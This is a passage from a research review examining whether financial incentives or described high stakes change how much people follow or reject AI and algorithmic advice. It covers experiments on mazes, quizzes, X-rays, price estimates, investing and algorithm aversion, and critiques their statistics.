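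Most of the harm from AI access remained when money was at stake. In the second experiment, access to AI lowered accuracy by 17 points without stakes and by 11 points with them. Participants with AI advice and money at stake gave 16.0 per cent right answers, 7.8 per cent "I don't know" and 76.2 per cent wrong answers. Under the payment rule, they lost an average of 6 cents per question, or 36 cents for the whole quiz, while participants without AI lost about 3 cents in total. Answering "I don't know" to all six questions would have taken no effort and avoided any loss.

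The confidence ratings in the first experiment suggest why so few did. Participants with AI advice rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100 without stakes and 73.5 with them, although they were right less than a fifth of the time. Someone who is 73.5 per cent sure of an answer expects to gain 0.735 × 10 − 0.265 × 10 = 4.7 cents by giving it. Most participants therefore saw no reason to hold back. A larger bonus would not have changed this unless it also made them doubt the advice.

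The main weakness is that nearly all the advice was wrong, so participants would have become more accurate whether they rejected advice at random or had learned to recognise bad advice. With an AI that is usually right, rejecting advice at random would have made them less accurate. Marcoccia and colleagues chose wrong advice deliberately, so that nobody could defend following it as sensible use of a reliable tool, but this means the experiments cannot show whether stakes help people tell good advice from bad.

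### Tasks in which pay brought no improvement

In another paper called *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had Mechanical Turk workers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Workers gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict and answered again. The researchers analysed data from 85 people who judged 16 reviews each. Forty received flat pay. The other 45 could earn a bonus in each half of the task. In one half, the bonus started at $2 and dropped by 80 cents for each mistake. In the other, it started at $1 and dropped by 10 cents for each mistake.

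Workers were right 48 per cent of the time with flat pay and 49 per cent with the bonuses. RAIR, the share of cases in which people switch from a wrong answer to right advice, was higher in the 80-cent half than with flat pay. But the effect size was only 0.023, meaning that a randomly chosen result from the 80-cent half would beat one from the flat-pay group about 51 per cent of the time if there were no ties. Haduong and Smith report a p-value of 0.008 for the difference. With 85 people, such a small difference would ordinarily be compatible with chance, so the test probably treated repeated decisions by the same person as independent.

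A figure caption in the paper also wrongly describes higher RAIR as less overreliance. RAIR covers cases in which the advice was right, so higher RAIR means less underreliance. The measure for overreliance is RSR, the share of cases in which people keep a right answer against wrong advice. Compared with flat pay, RSR was no better in the 80-cent half and slightly worse in the 10-cent half, so pay did not help workers catch wrong advice.

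Even the reported levels are doubtful. An appendix puts RAIR and RSR both below 0.1 on average. Taken literally, this means workers accepted fewer than one in ten valid corrections but gave in to wrong advice more than nine times out of ten. It is unlikely that they chose the worse answer so consistently, especially as they changed only 12 to 16 per cent of their decisions overall. The researchers may have calculated the rates differently from the definitions in the paper.

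The task and the pay gave workers little chance to do better. They were no better than chance at spotting fake reviews, and the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time. Workers who couldn't tell when the AI was wrong would therefore be right about half the time, whether they followed the AI or their own judgment. The bonus rule also made the "high" stakes barely higher for most workers. In the 80-cent half, three mistakes wiped out the bonus, and someone guessing on all eight reviews would make four on average. If the other seven answers are guesses, getting one more review right is worth about 12 cents on average in the 80-cent half and 10 cents in the other.

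A second experiment added explanations that highlighted the words that led to the AI's advice. Its 76 participants were 49 per cent accurate with either kind of pay, and RSR was again slightly worse in the 10-cent half than with flat pay. The researchers had rejected about 75 per cent of submissions to the two experiments because workers failed attention checks, seemed distracted or used AI to write answers. If a bonus works mainly by making careless workers pay attention, this screening removed most of the people it could have affected.

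Johnson offered larger sums. Fifty-two Prolific workers looked for signs of the invented bone disease in 40 X-rays, first alone and then with an AI that judged 28 of them correctly. The 24 workers in the low-stakes group expected a bonus of £1.50 for at least 75 per cent accuracy, shrinking to nothing at 60 per cent. The 28 workers in the high-stakes group expected £4.50 for at least 90 per cent, shrinking to nothing at 75 per cent, and also read that the disease was life-threatening.

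Under these rules, always following the AI was a worse strategy at high stakes than at low stakes. A worker who did so got 70 per cent of the answers right, which earned £1.50 × (70 − 60) / (75 − 60) = £1.00 in the low-stakes group and nothing in the high-stakes group. For a low-stakes worker who accepted all the right advice, catching two of the AI's 12 mistakes was enough for the full bonus, and further catches earned nothing. For a high-stakes worker who did the same, the first two catches earned nothing, but each one from the third to the eighth earned 75 pence.

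Yet the high-stakes group overrelied more. It was no more accurate overall, and its median RSR was 0.33 compared with 0.42 in the low-stakes group, a difference that just missed significance. The threshold may have discouraged people, since raising their accuracy from 65 to 74 per cent would earn them 90 pence more in the low-stakes group but nothing extra in the high-stakes group. However, workers in the high-stakes group spent longer on each case, which suggests that they were still trying. If anxiety were the cause, it should also have lowered their accuracy in the round without AI, but the groups did not differ there. Johnson suggests that workers who were unsure of their own judgement may have wanted to share responsibility with the AI.

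The result may also be a fluke. The effect size for overreliance was 0.27, which in a sample of 52 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, and Johnson tested several outcomes. Johnson reports the difference in time, 0.44 standard deviations, as significant, but with groups of this size it would ordinarily have a p-value of about 0.12. The paper's abstract also says that workers deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but the statistical model supports a weaker claim. At low stakes, workers were more likely to resist wrong advice when they took longer, while at high stakes they were about as likely to resist it whether they decided slowly or quickly.

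Both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5. Many workers in the low-stakes group chose the highest rating, so the question could hardly have detected a difference. There is no evidence that the stakes felt different to the two groups, but the ratings don't rule it out.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) measured people's general trust in a model's advice, both by asking them about it and by how often they revised their predictions to match the model's. The model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected their trust, but according to the review by Kaur and colleagues, the amount at stake did not. This is evidence that stakes don't make people generally more suspicious of advice or more deferential to it. It is weaker evidence about whether stakes help people catch mistakes,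 because people could reject more wrong advice and accept more right advice while their average trust stayed the same.

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, used money to imitate the high stakes that judges face in bail decisions. Participants became more sensitive to the machine's advice when they were rewarded for following it, but not when they were rewarded for finding the truth or avoiding particular kinds of mistake. They therefore responded to money when it was clear how to earn it. To earn a reward for finding the truth, they had to know when the machine was right, and a reward alone could not give them that knowledge.

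### Which explanation fits the results

The next table compares the five sets of experiments that allow at least some conclusion about wrong advice.

| Experiment and sample | Stakes compared | Feedback during the task | Could effort expose a mistake? | Result on wrong advice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, 114 people | 1 or 50 cents per maze | No | Yes | Less overreliance | About two wrong suggestions per person at each rate |
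| Shaw and Nave, 450 people | Nothing, or 20 cents and a lottery entry per right answer | Only with the bonus | Yes | Rejections rose from 20.0% to 42.3% | Money and feedback changed together |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, 812, 843 and 853 people | Nothing, or 10 cents gained or lost per answer | No | Rarely | Right answers rose from 7–11% to 14–17% | Rejecting any advice helped, because nearly all of it was wrong |
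| Haduong and Smith, 85 people | Flat pay, or 10 or 80 cents lost per mistake | No | Hardly | No improvement | Workers did no better than chance |
| Johnson, 52 people | £1.50 or £4.50, with a graver story | Only in practice | Partly | More overreliance | Small sample; money and story changed together |

The size of the payment alone does not explain the pattern. Ten cents gained or lost was enough to change behaviour in the film quiz, while the much larger bonus in Johnson's experiment came with worse results. Size explains more when considered relative to the effort required. Rejecting advice about a film took no effort, so a few cents could be enough. Checking a large maze took time, and 50 cents could pay for some of it. Reading a hotel review more carefully did not help workers identify fakes, so no bonus could have made the effort worthwhile. But Johnson's largest bonus was worth 75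 pence for each additional right answer within the range that earned a bonus, which should have justified a fair amount of checking.

Even without feedback, people overrelied less on the mazes and gave more right answers in the film quiz, so feedback is not necessary for an improvement. It may still explain why the improvement was so large for Shaw and Nave. A researcher could test this by repeating their experiment with four groups, who would receive neither a bonus nor feedback, only the bonus, only the feedback, or both. Feedback can also make an experiment less realistic, because people often learn much later, or never, whether an AI's advice was right. For example, a doctor who sends a patient home may not hear what happened to them.

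Whether people can recognise mistakes explains the results better. Workers could trace a path through a maze or test an answer to the bat-and-ball problem, and in both tasks those with higher pay followed wrong advice less often. Higher pay did not help with hotel reviews, where workers could not test the AI's verdict. The film quiz is only an apparent exception, because people could improve there by rejecting advice indiscriminately. If people cannot judge individual pieces of advice, higher stakes can only make them follow more or less advice overall. Whether that helps depends on how often the AI is right.

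This explanation does not account for every result. Johnson's workers had a guide to the symptoms and could look for them in the X-rays, so more effort should have helped at least some of them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, an accuracy bonus also did not reduce overreliance, although people could inspect evidence. Unless a pilot study has measured how well people can check the advice, researchers who see that a bonus had no effect can too easily decide that the task was impossible to check.

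Chance accounts for part of the disagreement. The gain in the film quiz appeared in three large experiments, and the increase in rejections that Shaw and Nave found is far too large to be due to chance. The two experiments that found the opposite effect or no clear effect have the smallest samples. Suppose that overreliance varies between people with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and that each person sees 12 cases with wrong advice, as in Johnson's experiment. With groups of 24 and 28 people, a researcher has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 22 points. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 10 points, the researcher needs about 130 people per group, or about 290 if each person sees only two such cases.

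Johnson's result could easily arise by chance if stakes had no effect on the task. It is less likely if higher stakes helped a lot, because chance would then have had to reverse the difference. The most plausible conclusion is that higher stakes did little to help people catch mistakes in the X-ray task, and it is unclear whether they did any harm.

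## Paying people to use an algorithm that beats them, including in investing

When an algorithm is more accurate than the people it advises, the main concern is underreliance. Simple formulas often predict better than experts in fields such as law, medicine and university admissions, according to a review of nearly a hundred field studies cited by Camerer and Hogarth. Following such a formula is both easier and more accurate than deciding alone, so the acceptance threshold implies that people should follow it whatever they are paid. But two early experiments found that people did worse with a good formula when money depended on their accuracy.

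### Early experiments in which pay backfired

In *Factors Influencing the Use of a Decision Rule in a Probabilistic Task* (1986), Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave participants the grades of 20 students and asked them to predict which students had won honours. Some participants also received a simple formula that they knew was right 70 per cent of the time, and the researchers warned them that it was hard to beat. According to a review by Camerer and Hogarth, participants with no money at stake generally used the formula and got 66 per cent of the predictions right, while those with 10 cents at stake on each prediction tended to abandon it and got 63 per cent right. A table in the review gives different figures: 70 per cent without payment, 64 per cent with payment per prediction, and 66 per cent with a prize for the best of 16 participants. Paid participants did worse in both versions, but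 the size of the drop is uncertain.

Very few overrides are enough to produce such a drop. Overriding the formula for a randomly chosen student lowers the chance of a right prediction from 70 to 30 per cent. Someone who does this for two of the 20 students will be right 66 per cent of the time on average, and someone who does it for three or four, about 63 per cent. Pay may have led to only one or two more overrides per person.

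Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, asked participants to predict the credit ratings of company bonds from three financial figures. Some also received a score that helped predict the rating. In some groups, the two most accurate of 51 participants each won a prize worth about $121 in 1997 money. The table shows the average number of correct predictions.

| | Without the score | With the score |
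|---|---|---|
| No prize | 4.64 | 6.38 |
| Prize for the top two | 5.58 | 6.04 |
| Effect of the prize | +0.94 | −0.34 |

The score added 1.74 correct predictions without the prize but only 0.46 with it. If each group had about 51 people, as the prize rule suggests, the drop of 0.34 could ordinarily be due to chance. The difference between the two columns is harder to attribute to chance, though part of it may be because people with the score had less room to improve.

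Camerer and Hogarth argue that pay made people try harder, and that people who already had a good formula could try harder only by adding their own judgement to it or ignoring it. This is plausible, but Arkes and colleagues did not measure effort directly. The explanation also assumes that participants overestimated their own ability. They had been told that the formula was right 70 per cent of the time, so those who wanted the money would have overridden it only if they thought they could spot its mistakes.

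Ashton's prize may also have encouraged participants to depart from the advice, since that is the only way to pull ahead in a tournament when rivals follow the same advice. Consistent with this, the prize raised the variance in the number of right predictions from 1.85 to 3.35 among people who had the score, but lowered it from 3.57 to 1.74 among those who did not. But a tournament cannot explain why participants in the honours experiment also did worse when they were paid for each prediction.

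### A large experiment on estimating prices

The best evidence on this question comes from Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*. They asked 1,489 people, with an average age of about 25, to estimate the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna from a photo, a description, review scores and a map. About a third received no advice. The others made a first estimate, saw an algorithm's estimate and then gave a final one. The researchers told half of those who received advice that the algorithm also drew on the judgement of five people who knew the Viennese property market. In each of these three groups, some received fixed pay, some were paid according to their own accuracy, and some competed in a tournament.

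Participants had good reason to follow the advice. In a regression that predicted the true price from both estimates, the algorithm's estimate received about 16 times as much weight as the participant's first estimate. The next table shows how the two kinds of incentive, compared with fixed pay, changed behaviour among people who saw the algorithm without the mention of human experts.

| | Apartment 1 | Apartments 2–5 | Apartments 6–10 |
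|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, individual performance pay | +0.14 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Weight of advice, tournament | +0.05 (could be chance) | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Seconds per apartment, individual performance pay | +24 | +8 | +4 (could be chance) |
| Seconds per apartment, tournament | +20 | +5 (borderline) | +4 (borderline) |

Both kinds of incentive modestly increased people's reliance on the algorithm, the opposite of what the early studies found. For a participant who first guesses €60, sees advice of €100 and would settle on €80 under fixed pay, a rise of 0.1 in the weight of advice moves the final estimate to €84.

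Performance pay also made people work longer, almost entirely on their first estimates. Over the ten apartments, they spent an average of 6.4 seconds longer on the first estimate and 0.9 seconds longer on the final one, and the 0.9-second difference could be due to chance. The extra work did not make the first estimates significantly more accurate. People on performance pay thus put more effort into their own estimates but were more willing to give them up. They may have learned how hard the task was, or they may have paid more attention to what would earn them money. They did not find the algorithm significantly more credible than people on fixed pay did.

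Mentioning human experts also increased reliance, by about 0.04 on average. Greiner and colleagues point out that it did so mainly when pay was fixed. On the first apartment, it raised the weight of advice by 0.09 under fixed pay but lowered it slightly under performance pay. In a follow-up survey, 1,516 people found the algorithm equally credible however the researchers described the division of labour between the experts and the AI.

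The effect of performance pay on accuracy is less clear. An early abstract, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, reported that incentives improved performance both with and without advice, but the published appendix mostly shows no statistically significant improvement. Access to the algorithm lowered the average error by 18 to 24 points, depending on the apartments. The researchers calculated that if everyone in a group had moved the same fraction of the way towards the advice, performance pay would have lowered the error by a further 1.5 points. A gain that small is hard to detect when some participants make much worse first estimates than others.

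On apartments 2 to 5, the tournament lowered the error of people without advice by about 10 points but made almost no difference to people with the algorithm, which resembles Ashton's result. But on the later apartments, the gain without advice shrank to about 3 points and was no longer significant. Competition may help people who have to rely on their own judgement and do little for those who already have a good algorithm.

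### Why the results differ

Greiner and colleagues' findings contradict the early studies more on reliance than on accuracy. Pay slightly lowered accuracy among people with a formula in the early studies, and it had no clear effect on accuracy in the Airbnb experiment. Chance may explain part of that difference, since the early losses in accuracy were small.

The format of the answers probably matters too. A participant who estimates a price can move most of the way to the advice and still keep part of their own estimate, whereas one who predicts whether a student won honours must either agree with the formula or override it. The judge-advisor design also lets people put effort into their own estimate before they see the advice. In the honours experiment, participants had the formula from the start, so they could show effort only by departing from it.

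People may also have been more aware of their limits in the Airbnb task. Few people know what a two-bedroom apartment in a particular district of Vienna rents for, and they can tell they are guessing. Grades seem easier to interpret, and someone may believe that a student with one bad mark but an otherwise excellent record is an exception to the formula. In Ashton's experiment, people without the score could do fairly well when they tried, so their confidence was partly justified.

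The tournament cannot be the main reason for the difference, because reliance rose under both kinds of incentive in the Airbnb experiment. Attitudes may also have changed, since people in the 1980s had far less experience of following a computer's recommendations. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. An inexpensive first step would be to repeat the honours experiment with the judge-advisor design, asking half the participants to predict yes or no and the other half to give a percentage.

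### Avoiding algorithms and preferring them

Two well-known papers seem to disagree about whether people like algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were reluctant to use an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. According to the summary in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), they were reluctant even when they had seen the algorithm outperform them. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) concluded in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement.

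A lack of real stakes for one set of participants cannot explain the difference. Dietvorst and colleagues tied each participant's bonus to the forecasts they chose, so people who avoided the better algorithm gave up money. More recent experiments with real money have also had mixed results, with some participants neglecting a better algorithm and others paying too much for a poor one.

The two papers differ in more important ways. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between forecasts, after showing some of them the algorithm's mistakes. Research on algorithm appreciation has mostly used the judge-advisor design, in which people can accept part of the advice. A participant might move 40 per cent of the way towards an algorithm's estimate but only 30 per cent towards another person's. They prefer the algorithm to the other person, yet still give their own estimate more weight than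 the algorithm's. If they had to choose between their own estimate and the algorithm's, they might well choose their own. The same person can therefore seem to favour algorithms in one experiment and distrust them in the other, even when both pay the same.

There seems to be no meta-analysis that gives separate estimates for paid and unpaid experiments on algorithmic advice, though one could in principle show whether paid participants rely on algorithms more. There are plenty of studies to include, since *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) mentions one review of 84 experiments and another of 80 studies. The broader literature on pay doesn't give a simple answer either. For instance, Bonner and Sprinkle (2002) found that incentives had mixed effects on performance in accounting studies, including Ashton's.

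Even a good meta-analysis would be hard to interpret, because economists nearly always pay for accuracy, psychologists often do not, and the two groups also tend to choose different tasks and participants. If paid participants relied more on algorithms, that might be because economists tend to study numerical forecasts rather than questions about medical treatment or romantic partners. Randomly assigning participants to different pay, as Greiner and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

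### Paid investment decisions in the laboratory

Investing is a hard test because luck makes it difficult to tell good advice from bad. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) had 143 German students predict 40 times whether the price of an invented share would rise or fall. Each time, the students could make their own forecast or use an algorithm's. A correct forecast earned 50 cents, whether it came from the student or the algorithm. The students knew that the algorithm was right 70 per cent of the time, and test questions checked that they understood this.

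The price depended on four published figures and a random influence. Participants knew the formula and had a calculator, so they could have matched the algorithm by doing 160 multiplications. Only five did. Anyone who guessed would be right about half the time. Leaving all 40 forecasts to the algorithm earned an average of €14, compared with €10 for guessing.

Participants left only 46 per cent of their forecasts to the algorithm. The share rose from 25 per cent in the first five rounds to 42 per cent in the next five, then levelled off at about half in the last 20. After every round, participants learned how the price had moved, what they had earned so far and what they would have earned by always using the algorithm. They kept making about half the forecasts themselves even though they could see how much money they were losing by it.

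Filiz and colleagues attribute the increase to feedback and financial incentives together. But everyone received the same pay and feedback, so the experiment cannot show how much the pay contributed. Practice alone may explain the increase. Camerer and Hogarth cite a few experiments in which one session of experience had about as much effect as raising pay at least threefold.

Early results could also mislead people. Someone who guesses has about a 36 per cent chance of getting at least as many right as the algorithm over the first five rounds, but only about a 4 per cent chance over 40. Gill and colleagues found that early luck can have lasting effects. Their participants played many rounds of rock–paper–scissors for money with an algorithm's help, and those who saw it fail early often underused it later. People who had rejected its advice tended to reject it again in the next round, whether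 or not rejecting it had helped.

Investors can also make the opposite mistake. Hanaki and colleagues showed participants a year of prices for real but unnamed shares and asked them to forecast the price 30 days later. Each forecast earned 20 points, minus one for each percentage point of error. Participants could then bid up to 10 points for advice on each forecast before revising it. Depending on the group, the advice came from a machine-learning algorithm, professional analysts or other students.

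Under this rule, advice that costs 5 points is worth buying only if it brings the forecast more than 5 percentage points closer to the true price. Participants bid the most for the algorithm's advice, although it was the least accurate of the three, and followed it as closely as the analysts' advice. They still overpaid in a second experiment, in which the researchers gave more frequent and detailed feedback, including the net gain or loss from buying advice. Participants raised their bids when advice had improved their forecasts, without properly considering whether the improvement had been worth the price of the advice.

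How advice is presented can also affect how much people will pay for it. In the investment game in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, participants were willing to pay an average of 1.0 game coins for AI advice without an explanation and 1.8 coins for AI advice with one. The explanations may have helped participants judge the advice, or only made it more appealing. By contrast, Hanaki and colleagues found that a detailed description of the algorithm did not significantly raise bids.

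These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies offered different alternatives to the algorithm. In the share-price experiment by Filiz and colleagues, participants who used the algorithm had to give up their own forecasts. Two other studies that Hanaki and colleagues describe compared algorithms with human professionals. Holzmeister and colleagues (2023) found that clients most preferred to hand their investment decisions to an algorithm, then to an expert whose pay depended on the client's results, and last to an expert on a fixed fee. Germann and Merkle (2023) found that participants cared mainly about returns and had no strong preference between an algorithm and a human fund manager. People may therefore be quite willing to use an algorithm instead of a professional, but reluctant to use one instead of their own judgment.

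### From laboratory investors to real clients

Some banks now offer robo-advisers, automated services that choose and manage customers' investments. Records from these services include decisions made with real savings at stake, but they cannot isolate the effect of stakes because clients differ from experiment participants in at least four ways.

Investment clients can lose far more than the students in the experiment. A student who guessed every forecast would have lost an average of €4 compared with using the algorithm. A client with €50,000 whose investments earn one percentage point less loses €500 in the first year. A loss of that size could justify spending a weekend comparing services, but it could also make people more reluctant to let software decide. Hanaki and colleagues cite a study by Yang and colleagues (2025) in which customers were more likely to follow advice from a human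 and an AI together than from an AI alone, especially for high-risk investments.

Real investment results also arrive much later than results in an experiment. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on choosing a pension portfolio, simulated the decades before retirement. Participants received a fixed payment and a bonus that depended on their portfolio's simulated wealth. The bonus gave them a reason to choose well, but they didn't have to wait 30 years or worry about their savings during a market crash. Someone who would follow the adviser in a simulation may therefore abandon it after one bad year as a real client.

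Delay matters more because investment returns are extremely noisy. Suppose an automated adviser earns an average of one percentage point a year more than a client would have earned alone, with a standard deviation of five points in the yearly difference. The client would need about 100 years of results for the average advantage to be twice its standard error. In the share-price experiment, the algorithm's advantage was usually clear within 40 rounds. Real clients have to judge an adviser by its fees, method or reputation, which may explain why a service that looks sophisticated can attract people even if its advice is poor.

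Finally, the clients of an automated adviser chose to sign up. Suppose 30 per cent of a bank's customers like such advice and would follow 90 per cent of it, while the rest would follow 30 per cent. If only the first group signs up, the bank will record a following rate of 90 per cent. In an experiment that randomly assigned customers to receive the advice, the rate would be 48 per cent. The 42-point gap would be due to who signed up, not how much money was at stake.

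A client who has signed up may also keep following the advice without doing anything, whereas the students had to choose between themselves and the algorithm 40 times. Someone who has forgotten the service looks the same in the records as someone who trusts it. But real clients have time to become better judges of advice. Camerer and Hogarth point out that laboratory experiments show only the short-run effects of incentives. Outside the laboratory, people with a lot to gain can take a course, practise or ask someone who knows more.

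Gill and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues (2022) in which store managers kept their initial attitude towards an algorithm even after it had produced good results. A bank could separate the effects of stakes from those of self-selection by offering the service to randomly chosen customers and, among those who accept, randomly varying how much of their savings it manages at first. Comparing clients with large and small accounts would be less informative, since richer clients may also be older or more experienced, or may already have a human adviser.

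### When pay favours the better source

The acceptance threshold implies that higher pay helps people choose the better source only if they know which one it is. Participants in the honours and share-price experiments knew the algorithm's accuracy from the start, but not their own. Higher pay should make people who overrate themselves less willing to follow an algorithm.

In the Airbnb experiment, performance pay raised the weight of advice by 0.15 among participants who were not overconfident and by 0.08 among those who were. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance, even though almost a thousand people received advice. A similar experiment would need about 3,700 such people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size. Pay increased reliance even in the overconfident group, so overconfidence does not always make incentives backfire.

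Some tasks let people compare their own answers with an algorithm's. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024), participants had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable items that fitted within a weight limit. The screen showed the total value and weight of the items they had selected, so they could see whether one solution was better than another. In one version, they earned £2 plus 10 pence for each percentage point of average performance above 70 per cent. They used the machine's solutions more often when those solutions were better. Investors can't compare portfolios this way when they choose them, because nobody knows a portfolio's future returns.

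Some participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues chose their own forecasts even after seeing the algorithm outperform them. They may have expected to improve, hoped their judgement would do better on the next case, or valued making the decision themselves more than the bonus. A larger bonus could overcome the last motive but would not correct the first two.

Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) have registered a relevant experiment, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*. Prolific workers count objects in images, with different rewards and time limits, and the researchers plan to account for how much participants think AI improves their chance of a right answer. A more direct test would give everyone 20 practice cases, then show half the participants at each level of pay their own score beside the algorithm's. The other half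 would see neither score. If people fail to use a better algorithm mainly because they don't know it is better, higher pay should increase its use mostly among those who have seen both scores. If higher pay increases its use just as much among the others, people must already have a fair idea of how bad their own guesses are.

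## Describing serious consequences instead of imposing them

A researcher can offer a month's income for a right answer, but can't let participants crash a car or send an innocent person to prison. Many researchers therefore describe serious consequences in the task's story. This costs nothing and lets them study decisions that would be unethical to stage. They can test whether people choose differently when they imagine that a mistake would be grave, but not what people do when they might really lose their job or hurt someone. Participants who don't care about the story also have no added reason to check the AI's advice.

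The story also has to be the only thing that changes, whereas Johnson raised the bonus as well.

### Refusing an algorithm for serious tasks

The team behind the share-price experiment also tested stakes that were described rather than imposed, in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023). They asked 143 German students to imagine running a business and choose whether an algorithm or human experts would provide its service. Each student saw one of six services. In every case, the algorithm succeeded 70 per cent of the time and the experts 60 per cent.

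Students received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded, which was decided by drawing a card from a pack of ten. Seven cards won if they had chosen the algorithm and six if they had chosen the experts, so the algorithm was worth 40 cents more on average, whatever the service. Before choosing, students rated how serious the decision was.

| Service | Average seriousness, 0 to 10 | Students who refused the algorithm |
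|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | 5.5 | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Matching people on a dating site | 6.3 | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Choosing recipes for food boxes | 7.9 | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| Evaluating criminal case files | 8.7 | 12 of 22 (55%) |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.4 | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Forty-nine per cent of students refused the algorithm for the three more serious services, compared with 29 per cent for the other three. Filiz and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that people would think harder about an important decision and notice that the algorithm was more likely to succeed. They call the result the "tragedy of algorithm aversion" because people avoided the algorithm most where mistakes would do the most damage.

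Saving effort cannot explain these refusals, because comparing 70 with 60 takes hardly any effort. Caution can't justify them either, since the experts fail more often. But the six services differ in more than the severity of their consequences. Students may distrust self-driving cars in particular, or think computers are good at weather forecasts and bad at law.

Filiz and colleagues tried to rule this out by dividing the six services into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. Dividing by severity produced the clearest difference, but dividing by how common automation already is came close (p = 0.056). This test is weak because any two divisions agree on four of the six services, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

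They also point out that the chance of choosing the algorithm fell by 3.9 percentage points for each extra point of rated seriousness, regardless of the service. But the ratings depended heavily on which service a student saw, so this analysis has the same problem. Among the three serious services, students refused the algorithm least often for the one they rated most serious, though the groups were so small that this could be chance.

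### A follow-up that varies only severity

According to *When it really matters* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2024), critics raised this objection at two conferences and in peer review. The researchers accepted it and ran a new experiment, which they published as *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026). In it, 150 students imagined managing a large company that needed outside advice on a complex decision. They could follow a management consultant who was right 60 per cent of the time or a computer program that was right 70 per cent of the time. A successful decision earned them €1.

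Half of the students read that the decision would barely affect the company's turnover and profit. The other half read that failure would hurt profits dramatically and might destroy the company. In the first group, 13 of 75 students (17 per cent) chose the consultant, compared with 23 of 75 (31 per cent) in the second. The difference of 13 points (p = 0.056, 95 per cent interval from about zero to 27 points) only weakly supports the earlier result.

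The effect was stronger among the 99 business students, of whom 12 per cent chose the consultant when little was at stake and 36 per cent when the company's survival was at stake. Filiz and colleagues suggest that these students may be more familiar with business decisions. But their figures imply that among the other 51 students, the share choosing the consultant was lower when the stakes were high, at 21 per cent (6 of 28) compared with 30 per cent (7 of 23). There is no obvious reason why a threat to the company would make engineering students more willing to choose the program. The difference between the two groups of students may be due to chance, and the result for all the students together is more reliable.

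The fixed pay also makes it easier to find that people avoid algorithms when the stakes are high. Suppose a student would give up 8 cents to have the human consultant advise on a trivial decision instead of the program, and 12 cents for a decision that could ruin the company. Choosing the consultant costs 10 cents on average in both cases, so the student would choose the program for the trivial decision and the consultant for the serious one.

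A real manager would have more to lose. Choosing the consultant, who fails more often than the program, might cost the company an average of €1,000 on the trivial decision and €10 million on the serious one. The manager's reluctance to use the program would have to grow in similar proportion to affect both decisions equally. Students who fully imagined themselves in the manager's place would take the larger loss into account, but their pay gave them no reason to.

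Filiz and colleagues see no point in paying more for the serious decision when each student faces only one of the two decisions, because students would not notice the difference. In their earlier paper, they guessed that paying €8 instead of €4 would change little. That may be right for such a small increase, but people can respond to a sum without having seen a different one. The students in Nairobi worked longer for the larger bonus, although each was offered only one amount.

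### Other stories, including advice from chatbots

Other studies of described stakes have had mixed results. Filiz and colleagues cite hypothetical scenarios by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova in which people lost, for example, a loan or a job contract because of an algorithm's mistake. The severity of the consequences did not affect how strongly participants demanded improvements to the algorithm. By contrast, Nguyen found in an online experiment with 120 adults that people trusted automated decisions less when the risk seemed higher and humans had less control. Neither result shows whether people would use the algorithm, since someone can demand a better algorithm and still prefer it to a human.

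Filiz and colleagues also cite Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), who mainly studied whether a task seems objective or subjective. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) summarises their experiments with Facebook advertisements. Users clicked more often on ads offering dating advice from a human than from an algorithm, but the source made no difference for financial advice. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo and colleagues explain that people expect algorithms to do badly at tasks that seem to require emotion or intuition.

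The kind of task does not seem to explain the results with the six services. The students accepted the algorithm for dating more often than for almost anything else, and dividing the services by whether they require human skills such as empathy made no difference. Still, the Facebook results suggest that when a study compares stories about different tasks, people may respond to the kind of task and not to its importance.

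Recent experiments with advice from language models also have this problem. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), 285 American adults received $3 each to judge personal finance advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online community. Each of the eight scenarios had a different combination of high or low stakes, high or low uncertainty, and advice that was easy or hard to verify. Comparing high with low stakes therefore means comparing four decisions with four different ones.

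The type of decision mainly affected how risky or unsafe the advice seemed. The stakes did not significantly change how closely participants' judgements of the advice were related to their trust in it or to whether they would feel comfortable following it. Comfort was also easy to report, because participants did not have to invest any money as the advice suggested.

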